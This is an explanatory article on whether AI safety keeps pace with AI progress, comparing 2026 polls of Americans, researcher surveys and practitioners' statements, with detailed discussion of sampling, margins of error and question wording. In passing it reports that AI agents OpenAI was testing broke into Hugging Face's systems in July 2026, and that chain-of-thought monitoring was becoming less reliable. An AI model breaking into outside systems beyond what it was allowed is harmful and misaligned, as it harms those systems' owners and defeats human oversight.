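# Is AI safety keeping pace with AI progress? What surveys of the public, researchers and practitioners show

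## What it means to say that safety is not keeping pace

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence through testing, technical safeguards, company policies, laws and research on how AI systems behave. Many people inside and outside the AI industry believe these measures are falling behind the systems they are meant to control, especially frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Researchers have surveyed opinion on such matters since at least 2016, but they have asked very different groups of people differently worded questions, so two percentages that seem to measure the same belief often measure different ones.

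Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expressed a recent version of the belief that safety is not keeping pace in a post that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. He expects AI to do a growing share of AI research, and thinks this could bring a rush of advances in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text from a very large dataset, as soon as 2027. He thinks AI will probably also help with alignment (making systems act as people intend) and monitoring, but he called that progress "unlikely to be fast enough" to allow pretraining to speed up as much as it could. He proposed that developers agree on common limits and keep to them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea, but Pachocki did not specify the initial limit or its timing, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist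 urges industry limits on AI development*.

Pachocki is making a forecast about two rates of progress, not accusing companies of neglecting safety research. Someone could accept his forecast but reject the limits he proposes, or support those limits for other reasons.

### Four separate claims

Reporting on AI often runs together four claims that surveys can measure separately:

- The pace claim: AI is developing too fast.
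- The priority claim: safety research gets too little money, staff or attention.
- The safeguards claim: the protections now in place are inadequate.
- The slowdown claim: someone should slow development down.

Each claim calls for a different kind of evidence. Testers can check the safeguards claim, at least in part, by trying to defeat the safeguards. The priority claim is about how companies and governments divide their resources. People who make the pace claim seldom say whether they mean that AI is moving too fast for regulators, workers, schools or the people who test it. The slowdown claim is a recommendation, and people who make it usually also have a view on whether a slowdown is possible, whether rivals would join in and whether it is worth delaying AI's benefits.

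These claims are easily merged. For example, the summary of *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026), a September 2026 article for the American broadcaster NPR, reports in one sentence that some researchers worry the industry is moving too fast while safety measures lag. That is a fair summary of what many of them think, but a pollster who used it as a question could not tell which of the two claims a respondent had agreed with.

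Longer statements by practitioners, the people who build, test, govern or secure AI systems, can be broken down in the same way. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". This is a safeguards claim with a time limit. He also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and urged governments to make international coordination a top priority. These are claims about who should act. He hardly made the priority claim. He wrote that OpenAI invests heavily in alignment and that its model GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. He also gave an argument for speed, that defenders will need powerful AI against the dangers that other AI poses.

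In the *Newsweek* opinion article *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*, Jev Wray (2026) argues that safeguards are falling behind, but calls indiscriminate restrictions on AI's capabilities a mistake. He would rather set boundaries on what systems may do, where they may operate and how much they may do unsupervised. Paul Christiano, who co-invented the now standard method of training models on human feedback, does want a slowdown, partly so that developers can prepare for a later one. According to the host's summary that opens *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it will matter more.

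The word "slow" is imprecise. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relayed an Axios report about staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. It described some researchers who thought companies might have to restrict access to their most advanced systems, and others who questioned whether companies should keep training more capable models at all. Laboratories could restrict access and still keep building, but both groups might give the same answer on a questionnaire that asks whether AI should slow.

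People also confuse claims about today's AI systems with claims about future ones. In late November 2026, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) described significant limitations in current safety techniques and a lack of reliable evidence that these would suffice for substantially more capable systems. The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read this passage to a parliamentary committee, and The Straits Times quoted it in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a headline that omits the directors' uncertainty. A person who worries only about later systems could consistently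 tell a pollster that present safeguards are good enough.

A survey respondent can accept the claim about pace without accepting the other three. Ruth, an invented example, is a hospital pharmacist who says that AI is developing too fast because new AI tools reach her department faster than anyone can learn to use them. She has no complaint about the tools' safeguards and thinks safety researchers already have enough money. She would oppose a slowdown because the next tool may catch drug interactions that the current one misses.

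If Ruth's experience had been different, she would hold a different claim alone. Suppose a tool leaked patient records because the supplier had left a standard protection switched off. She could then call the safeguards inadequate but have no objection to the speed of development, and want the supplier to use the protection it already had, without new research or delay. Or she might be content with the speed and the safeguards but think such a consequential technology deserves more safety research. The slowdown claim is the hardest to hold alone, but Ruth might find the pace so far about right, be satisfied with the safeguards and research budgets, and still want companies to slow down now because she expects the next systems to put pharmacists out of work.

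Surveys use two kinds of question that measure different opinions. Pace questions have respondents say whether AI is developing too fast, at about the right speed or too slowly. Trade-off questions have them choose between two goods, such as safety and speed. The same person could answer "too fast" to a pace question and choose speed over safety in a trade-off question.

### The groups whose views researchers measure

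Surveys of the general public, meaning all the adults of a country, are good evidence of what people want, fear and are willing to accept, which matters to a government however advanced safety engineering is. They can't reliably show whether a particular safeguard works, because most adults have never seen the results of a safety test.

Informed publics are people outside AI development whose work requires them to follow it, such as security and foreign-policy professionals. They may know a lot about treaties, deterrence or regulation but still depend on what companies disclose about AI systems.

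Published AI researchers are people with papers in the field's journals or conferences. Conferences publish their authors' names, so a survey team can compile a nearly complete list, invite everyone on it and count how many reply. The list includes many academics who have never worked on a frontier model. They have technical knowledge but may not know what happens inside the few companies that train such models.

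Staff at frontier laboratories see evidence about unreleased models that outsiders do not. Pachocki's pessimism in September, for example, rested partly on OpenAI's own evaluations of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Those evaluations indicated that OpenAI could rely on the technique less and less. But employees also have confidentiality agreements, careers and often shares to consider. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026 at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Financial stakes that large could bias what employees say in either direction, because a frank warning may alarm investors or persuade them that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

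AI safety specialists know the weaknesses of current safeguards best, but many chose the work because they already thought the danger was serious. A high level of concern among them therefore reflects both expertise and self-selection, and a survey alone cannot show how much each contributes.

These groups overlap. A safety researcher at Anthropic who publishes at a leading conference belongs to three of them, so the groups' totals can't be added together. Survey teams have also asked the groups different questions. American pollsters have often asked the public about the speed of AI development, while the longest-running survey of AI researchers has asked how much priority safety research should get. Even if 60% of the public and 60% of researchers were worried, they could be worried about different things.

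### How to read a survey percentage

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being invited. For example, a pollster might draw home addresses at random from a postal list. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers, usually people who have joined an online panel for small rewards.

Neither sample will match the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. If women make up 51% of adults but 60% of a sample, the pollster counts each woman's answer as 0.85 of a response (51 divided by 60) and each man's as about 1.23. Weighting corrects only the imbalances the pollster knows about and has population figures for. If the women who join online panels are more enthusiastic about technology than other women, weighting by sex will not correct for that difference.

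Researchers can test how much the type of sample matters when the true answer is known. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports on a common questionnaire given to 29,937 American adults in the summer of 2021. The respondents came from three probability-based panels and three opt-in suppliers, with a target of 5,000 people from each. Pew weighted every sample on the same 12 variables, including education, age, sex, religion, voter registration and frequency of internet use. It then compared the weighted results with high-quality government data on 28 variables, covering subjects such as voting, health and work, and averaged the gaps. Even with identical weighting, the opt-in samples had twice as much error as the probability-based ones.

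Survey researchers still disagree about whether probability samples are generally more accurate than opt-in samples. *The Accuracy of Measurements* quotes two task forces of the American Association for Public Opinion Research. The first concluded in 2010 that samples of volunteers were generally less accurate. The second noted in 2013 that such samples had often done well in election polling, found the evidence less clear elsewhere, and added that opt-in methods had changed a good deal. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that readers can no longer judge a survey's accuracy by whether it is labeled a probability sample. They disclose that they work for Verasight, a firm that sells both kinds of sample. The dispute is hard to settle for opinions about AI because there is no government record of how many people think AI is moving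 too fast. Pew's benchmarks were facts about people's lives, so accuracy on them is only indirect evidence of accuracy on attitudes.

The margin of error is how far a survey percentage is likely to differ from the true population figure because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. With 1,000 respondents and a share of 50%, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way. With 100 respondents it is nearly 10, which matters for surveys of small professional groups. The margin on a change between two polls of 1,000 people is wider, at about 4.4 points, so a move from 50% to 53% may be due to chance alone. Weighting usually widens these margins further. Opt-in samples have no margin of error in the strict sense, because nobody knows each person's chance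 of selection, and the margin pollsters report for them depends on a statistical model.

A survey's margin of error does not account for people who decline to answer. The response rate is the share of those invited who take part. Nonresponse bias arises when the people who answer hold different views from those who do not. Its size is the share who did not answer multiplied by the gap in opinion between the two groups, so a low response rate does not bias the results if the groups hold similar views.

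Suppose a team invites 10,000 AI researchers to take a survey and 1,500 reply. Of these, 60% say that safeguards are inadequate, but only 40% of the 8,500 who did not reply would have said so. The true figure is 43%, so the survey is off by 17 points, even though its margin of error is about 2.5 points. A real team would not know the 40% figure, but it could compare the two groups on traits it does know, such as country or seniority, and hope that groups similar in those traits also hold similar opinions.

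Signed statements are an even weaker measure of how common a view is, because the number of signatures does not show how many people saw the text and chose not to sign.

Salience is how readily a concern comes to mind unprompted. A question that mentions AI prompts the respondent, who may agree that AI is dangerous without having thought about it all month. After the American midterm elections of November 2026, Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* cited one poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. More voters still cited other matters, including the cost of living and government corruption. The 56% is also hard to interpret because it combines AI with data centres, and campaigns against data centres have so far focused on noise, electricity bills and the environment.

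### From the first researcher survey to the slowdown calls of 2026

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, first ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016 among authors at leading AI venues, and repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. The open letters of 2023 brought researchers' warnings to a wide audience, and Britain set up its AI institute the same year. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and protesters marched in San Francisco under the slogan "Stop the AI Race". Pachocki's two essays followed in September and November. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's stock-market debut, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement about the risks of Anthropic's work. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the statement has more than 1,000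 signatories. On 30 November Burnham told Parliament that he would make control of AI the main aim of Britain's G20 presidency. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported.

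## Polls asking Americans whether AI is developing too fast

Four polling organisations ran five polls between January and September 2026 that asked Americans about the pace of AI development. In each poll, between 60% and 71% said AI is moving too fast, and no more than 8% said it is moving too slowly. Much of the 11-point difference between the highest and lowest majorities probably comes from how the pollsters asked the question.

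The most recent of the five polls is by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of adults thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Another 27% chose "about right", according to an Associated Press story published in the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Pew Research Center (2026) had the largest sample, interviewing 5,119 adults in February and publishing the results in June.

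YouGov, a commercial pollster, asked about the pace of AI development twice in three weeks for *The Economist*. In early May, 71% of respondents said "too fast" (Economist/YouGov, 2026), and around the start of June, 65% said "too quickly" (Economist/YouGov, 2026). Respondents in this series come from YouGov's opt-in panel, according to its notes on a July poll (YouGov, 2026). Fox News (2026) surveyed only registered voters and asked about the use of AI, not its development.

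| Poll, with 2026 dates | Sample and reported margin | Mode | Question (exact words in quotation marks) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 | Live telephone, or online after a text message | Whether the use of AI in the United States is moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | not reported |
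| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 5,119 adults, ±1.6 | Probability panel, mostly online, some telephone | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing..." | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 1,549 adult citizens, ±3.5 | Opt-in online panel | "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" | 71% | 27% | 2% | no such option |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens, ±3.5 | Opt-in online panel | "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
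| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | Probability panel, online and telephone | Whether AI technology in the United States is developing too fast, too slow or about right | 64% | 27% | 8% | not reported |

Poll results depend partly on whether people can answer "not sure", and YouGov's two polls give a rough idea of how much. In early May YouGov offered three answers. Three weeks later it added "Don't know", and 12% of respondents chose it. The share answering "too quickly" was 6 points lower than in the first poll, and the share content with the pace was 5 points lower. Undecided people seem to split about evenly between those two answers when they can't say they are undecided. The comparison is imperfect because YouGov also reworded the question and surveyed different people. But if the 16% who told Pew they were not sure had split the same way, Pew's 63% would have been about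 71%, the same as YouGov's figure for early May.

The share answering "too slow" also varies. It was 6% in the Fox News poll and 8% in the AP-NORC poll, which both asked about AI in the United States, but only 1% or 2% in the three polls that named no country. Mentioning the United States may remind some people of rival countries, but this explanation is a guess because the polls also differ in several other ways.

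*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 adults conducted between 19 and 23 March, asked whether AI development was moving faster than they had expected, about as fast, or not as fast. In all, 51% said faster, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. The question measures surprise, not whether people think development is too fast. An AI enthusiast could answer "faster", and someone who had long dreaded rapid progress could answer "about as fast", so the 51% doesn't show that people are less concerned than the other polls suggest.

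Questions about the pace of AI also don't record people's reasons. The Associated Press interviewed a Minnesota truck driver, Ron Theusch, who was mainly concerned about losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also mentioned the film *Terminator*. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, feared that people would overuse AI and lose personal connections, but said "the speed doesn't really bother me". In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The 64% probably includes both people worried about safety measures and people worried about jobs.

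### How precise the figures are

AP-NORC reports a margin of error of 2.9 points for its 2,140 interviews. For a share of 50%, a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25/2,140), or about 2.1 points. AP-NORC's margin is larger because of the design effect, the factor by which weighting and the sampling method increase the variance of a result. Variance grows with the square of the margin, so the design effect here is (2.9/2.1)², or about 1.9. Dividing the 2,140 interviews by this factor gives an effective sample of roughly 1,140, meaning the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of that size.

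Weighting reduces the effective sample size because it makes the result depend more on some respondents than on others. If half of a sample had a weight of 1.5 and the other half a weight of 0.5, the design effect would be the average squared weight, (2.25 + 0.25)/2 = 1.25, and the effective sample would be a fifth smaller than the actual one. AP-NORC adjusts for many factors. In its July poll, for example, it weighted respondents to match government population figures and the turnout and result of the 2024 presidential election (AP-NORC, 2026).

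The same calculation gives an effective sample size of about 3,750 for Pew, 880 for Quinnipiac and, using YouGov's modelled margin, 780 for each YouGov poll. Fox News reports a margin of error of 3 points, which matches a simple random sample of 1,005, so it seems to have left out the effect of weighting. With a design effect like AP-NORC's, the Fox News margin would be about 4.2 points.

AP-NORC's 64% could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 67%, but even the low end is a majority, so the basic finding holds. Precision matters more when comparing polls.

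### Whether opinion moved after the incidents of 2026

AP-NORC began interviewing on 24 September, after a summer in which AI agents from large companies had broken into outside computer systems. Its 64% is almost identical to Pew's 63% in February and YouGov's 65% around the start of June, but the polls are too different to show whether opinion changed over the summer.

Sampling error could explain some of the change between polls. The margin of error on a difference between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, or about 3.3 points for Pew and AP-NORC and 4.5 for YouGov and AP-NORC. The choice of earlier poll for comparison matters more. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so hardly anyone was recorded as unsure. The closest match in that respect is YouGov's early May poll, in which 71% said "too fast". AP-NORC's share was 7 points lower than that, a drop that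 sampling error would not readily explain, but 1 point higher than Pew's. A real fall would be surprising after that summer's events, and differences in wording and sampling could have produced an apparent one.

Pace questions also don't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who thought in February that AI was moving slightly too fast and was alarmed by September would give the same answer both times. Only the third or so of adults who did not already say "too fast" could have raised the total.

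Changes in opinion are easier to track when one pollster repeats the same question. Since 2021, Pew has asked a more general question about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52% in summer 2023, so answers to this question can shift quickly. Pew Research Center (2026) shows that the share then stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey through the last week of June 2026. Because that last survey came shortly before the July break-in at Hugging Face, it is a good baseline, and a repeat would show whether concern has risen since.

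Answers to some repeated questions had become more negative before the incidents. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults who told Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes polling by Bentley University and Gallup in which the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. So if a pollster now finds more worry than in 2025, part of the increase may predate the incidents.

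In October, ABC News, *The Washington Post* and the pollster Ipsos asked about particular AI risks. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. The summer's news may have influenced those answers, but a single poll can't show whether opinions changed.

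A very large swing is still unlikely. If the share saying "too fast" had climbed to 80% or 85%, the polls would probably have shown it despite their different wording. The share could have risen or fallen by several points.

### Party and age

In every poll that reported the two parties separately, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that AI is moving too fast, though most Republicans said so too. The gap varied widely. It was 9 points in YouGov's early May poll, reported in *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026), with Democrats at 77%, independents at 69% and Republicans at 68%. Three weeks later, YouGov found a 5-point gap, with Democrats at 71%, Republicans at 66% and independents at 59%. AP-NORC found a 22-point gap in September, with Democrats at 76% and Republicans at 54%.

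Sampling error can't account for a gap of 22 points. In a July poll of 1,165 adults, AP-NORC (2026) reported margins of error of 5.4 points for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans. The September sample was nearly twice as large, so its margins should be about 4.0 and 4.4 points, and the margin on the gap between the parties about 6. The July poll also counted people who lean towards a party as belonging to it, whereas YouGov reported independents separately. If AP-NORC's September poll counted leaners this way too, that would normally narrow its gap, since leaners tend to be less partisan.

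Almost all of the difference between AP-NORC and YouGov's early May poll is among Republicans. The two polls differ by one point among Democrats (77% and 76%) and by 14 points among Republicans (68% and 54%). Republicans may have followed President Trump, who has opposed slowing AI development for fear that China would gain an advantage. Or they may have reacted to a question specifically about AI in the United States. If many Republicans did change their minds over the summer, worry could have grown among other people even though the national figure stayed fairly steady.

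On age, the pollsters contradict each other. YouGov's early May poll had older people as the more worried, with 79% of those aged 65 and over saying "too fast" and 64% of adults under 30. Fox News also found voters of 65 and over more likely to say so than those under 30. At AP-NORC the order was reversed. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, gives 70% for adults under 30 and 60% for those aged 60 and over, and the Associated Press story confirms the direction without giving the figures. (Pointer writes that these people think the technology "should be slowed", which turns an answer about pace into a recommendation.)

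Chance could explain either of these age gaps more easily than the contradiction between them. If AP-NORC interviewed 350 people under 30 and 650 aged 60 or over, the margin of error on its 10-point gap would be about 9 points. If YouGov had perhaps 300 young and 350 older respondents, the margin on its 15-point gap would be about 11 points. But the gaps run in opposite directions, so they differ by 25 points, and the margin on that difference would be about 14.

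YouGov's use of volunteers does not fully explain this either, because Fox News drew its sample at random from a voter file and found the same order as YouGov. Timing might matter, since the two polls in which older people were more worried both came before July. If older Republicans had since adopted the president's view, the share saying "too fast" would fall among both Republicans and older people, but checking this would require age figures within each party.

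Young adults are more consistently negative about AI's effects than about its speed. In Pew's February survey, 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. In the October poll by ABC, the *Post* and Ipsos, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Young people who expect harm may be thinking of jobs. In YouGov's early May poll, 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families rely on, compared with 51% of all adults.

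### Confidence in government and companies

Saying that AI is developing too fast comes closer to saying that safety is falling behind when the person also doubts that anyone will keep AI under control. Pew asked about such doubts in the same February survey. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In both years, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Only 5% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the government, and 8% in companies.

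Pew reported the answers on pace and on confidence separately, but the totals limit how many people could have given both. Since 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 67% thought the government was unlikely to regulate it well, between 30% and 63% of adults must hold both views. The minimum is 30% because the two shares add up to 130%. The corresponding minimum for doubting companies is 22%. Although the range is wide, the overlap describes the belief that safety is not keeping pace better than the 63% does alone.

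Some respondents' doubts about the government also evidently depend on who is in power. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in federal regulation of AI. By 2026, under Trump, the Republican figure had fallen to 61% and the Democratic figure had risen to 74%. Fox News found a similar pattern in January, when 63% of voters lacked confidence but 57% of the president's "MAGA" supporters had some or a great deal. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to lack confidence in companies in 2024, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats did, compared with 53% of Republicans.

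### Why rising chatbot use has not ended the concern

Americans have taken up AI quickly while saying it is moving too fast. Pew found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% who had ever used one in 2024, though the question wording changed, so the figures are not quite comparable. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who never use AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. Between the same two Quinnipiac surveys, the share using AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%, and the share expecting more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points.

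Chatbot users and people who think AI is advancing too quickly could in principle be mostly different people. About half of adults don't use chatbots. If all of them had told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, users who agreed would make up only 12% of adults, or about a quarter of all users. If users were as likely as non-users to say "too quickly", users who gave that answer would make up 31% of adults.

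Other results suggest that the overlap is well above the minimum. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, and those under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm society. In Quinnipiac's poll, people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were both more concerned and more excited than those who felt they knew hardly anything. Half of the first group were very concerned, against 31% of the second, and 44% were excited, against 12%.

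Americans are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In Pew's survey, 40% of adults expected AI's effect on society to be negative and 16% expected it to be positive. Asked about the effect on them personally, 31% expected it to be negative and 23% positive. Of all adults surveyed, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Around the start of June, YouGov found adults almost evenly divided on how AI would affect them personally, but 41% expected it to do the economy more harm than good and 17% expected the opposite. YouGov noted that on many other subjects, too, Americans tend to be more hopeful about their own lives than about other people's.

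Using AI is consistent with wanting its makers to develop it more slowly, since one person who gives up a chatbot loses its help without noticeably slowing AI down. The Associated Press interviewed Stephanie Stewart, a junior-high science teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI to create assignments. She is also deeply concerned about what it does to children and frustrated that the president opposes regulating it.

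## How answers change with the question: safeguards, slowdowns and trade-offs

How alarmed Americans look about AI can depend on the alternatives a pollster offers them. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Of these, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban on building more powerful AI, but only 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safeguards.

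### Safety against speed

Large majorities usually favor caution when a survey question poses a trade-off. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs came later, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). The other 23% wanted quick development, even if it led to mistakes. Gallup asked a similar question that year with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works to keep the United States ahead in technology. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80% wanted the government to keep its safety and data-security rules for AI "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly".

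Four later polls fit the same pattern: one from the AI Policy Institute, a Fox News poll (*Voters say go slow on AI development*), a university survey (Rutgers, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 2026), and a Reuters/Ipsos poll (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

| Poll | Cautious answer | Fast answer | Cautious | Fast | Neither or unsure |
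| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Axios Harris, 2025 (Axios) | Go slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs come later | Go quickly for breakthroughs, even with mistakes | 77% | 23% | none |
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% | 11% |
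| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% | few or none |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Government reviews advanced models before release | No new review requirements, help companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | Regulate AI strictly because of its risks | Regulate it minimally to promote innovation | 59% | 25% | 16% |
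| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 (The Straits Times) | Ensure AI is developed safely and responsibly | Stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% | 23% | 4% |

The two answers in the Harris poll add up to 100%, so people content with the current speed of AI had to choose one of them. Most of them probably chose the slow answer, because the fast one meant accepting mistakes.

Offering a middle option makes a large difference. In mid-December 2025, CBS News (2025) asked adults whether the Trump administration was focusing too much, about the right amount or not enough on "promoting AI development". 45% said too much, 43% about right and 12% not enough. A Fox News poll that finished interviewing two days before CBS began found 8 in 10 voters on the cautious side. The two questions differ in other ways, and mentioning the administration brings in people's feelings about Trump. But many voters who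 would have told CBS "about right" probably gave Fox the cautious answer.

Pollsters also differ in whether they state the downsides of caution. Few people favour irresponsible development, and respondents could give Reuters and Ipsos the "safely and responsibly" answer without accepting any delay. Gallup stated a downside for both answers, so its 80% is better evidence that people would accept slower progress. But Gallup did not tell respondents how much slower progress would be, and Vigers and Lall note that the poll did not cover which rules people wanted to keep. The phrase "AI safety and data security" also combines two aims, so the 80% includes people who mainly want their personal information protected.

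On Gallup's other questions, 97% of respondents agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but there was less agreement on who should write them. Respondents could pick more than one answer, and 54% chose the US government, 53% chose companies working together and 16% would let each company make its own rules. For safety tests before release, 72% wanted independent experts to do them, 48% the government and 37% the companies.

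The smallest majority in the table, Rutgers' 59%, may reflect the word "strictly". A person who wanted moderate rules had no matching answer.

As on the pace question, polls differ on whether older or younger people are more likely to favour going slowly. In the Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers favoured going slowly, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials. Fox News found voters under 30 more likely to support a slower pace than those aged 65 and over. Fox's answer option for moving fast mentioned China, which may have drawn older voters to it, though the Harris and Fox samples also differ.

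### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Three pollsters measured support for a slowdown between 13 and 20 September 2026, just after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for one. They asked about different degrees of restraint.

Most of the 2,051 adults interviewed by CBS News and YouGov wanted to slow AI development down, and very few wanted to stop it completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 55% said slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or gave no answer. Public First, a London research firm, asked 2,064 adults for Politico about a pause. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 48% favored pausing, 31% favored continuing and 22% didn't know. The pause question had no option for slowing development without halting it. Harris voters were more likely than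 Trump voters to want a pause, by 58% to 44%.

These shares are well below those for the trade-off questions. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which asked the same people both questions, 73% put safe development first and 55% called a slowdown a good thing, so at least 18% chose safety without endorsing a slowdown. They may think companies can make AI safe at the present speed, or they may be undecided. The share of Americans who prefer safety to speed is therefore not a measure of how many want a slowdown.

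A split-sample experiment is the cleanest way to measure the effect of wording. The pollster randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question, so only wording or chance can explain a difference in the answers. The AI Policy Institute's three questions about a ban come close to this design. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe.

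- Against no regulation, the ban won by 63% to 17%.
- Against regulatory guardrails, meaning mandatory safety and security measures for the most advanced models, the ban lost by 21% to 66%.
- Guardrails beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.

Support for nearly the same ban fell by 42 points when the alternative changed. Together, the answers suggest that most voters put guardrails first, a ban second and no regulation last. The AI Policy Institute's report on the survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), similarly describes the 63% as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition".

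The institute found the same pattern with data centres. When the alternative was a local data centre with no rules for its AI, 57% of voters preferred to have no data centre. The share was 38% if the data centre's AI systems had guardrails.

The institute says it used split samples for some subjects. All voters seem to have been asked the three questions about banning more powerful AI, because the published results give a separate number of respondents where only some people answered, and they give none here. If so, voters could compare the options, and those who had just read about guardrails may have judged the ban differently. A drop of 42 points is still far too big to be due to chance, and order effects would have to be unusually strong to produce most of it.

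### What people expect of safeguards

Half of Americans expect developers to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, published the survey. Altogether, 75% expected somebody to develop expert-level AI, so about two-thirds of that group expected minimal safeguards. Another 15% expected something to prevent its development.

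Expecting minimal safeguards is closer to believing that safety is not keeping pace than any answer about speed is. But it is a forecast, and a person who thinks the dangers are exaggerated could also expect minimal safeguards and be content with them.

Respondents read a long description before they answered. It defined expert-level AI as systems that "independently pursue complex goals" and perform as well as skilled experts, then listed seven abilities, such as managing corporate strategy and writing software for critical infrastructure. It ended with one sentence on the controversy, in which supporters see "many benefits" and critics see "significant risks". Most people would need an explanation like this to answer at all, and this one is fairly balanced. The description of superhuman AI is more argumentative. Respondents read that, according to many AI researchers, going from expert-level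 to superhuman AI could take "months or even weeks". Researchers disagree about that, and a respondent who accepted it would have good reason to worry about safeguards.

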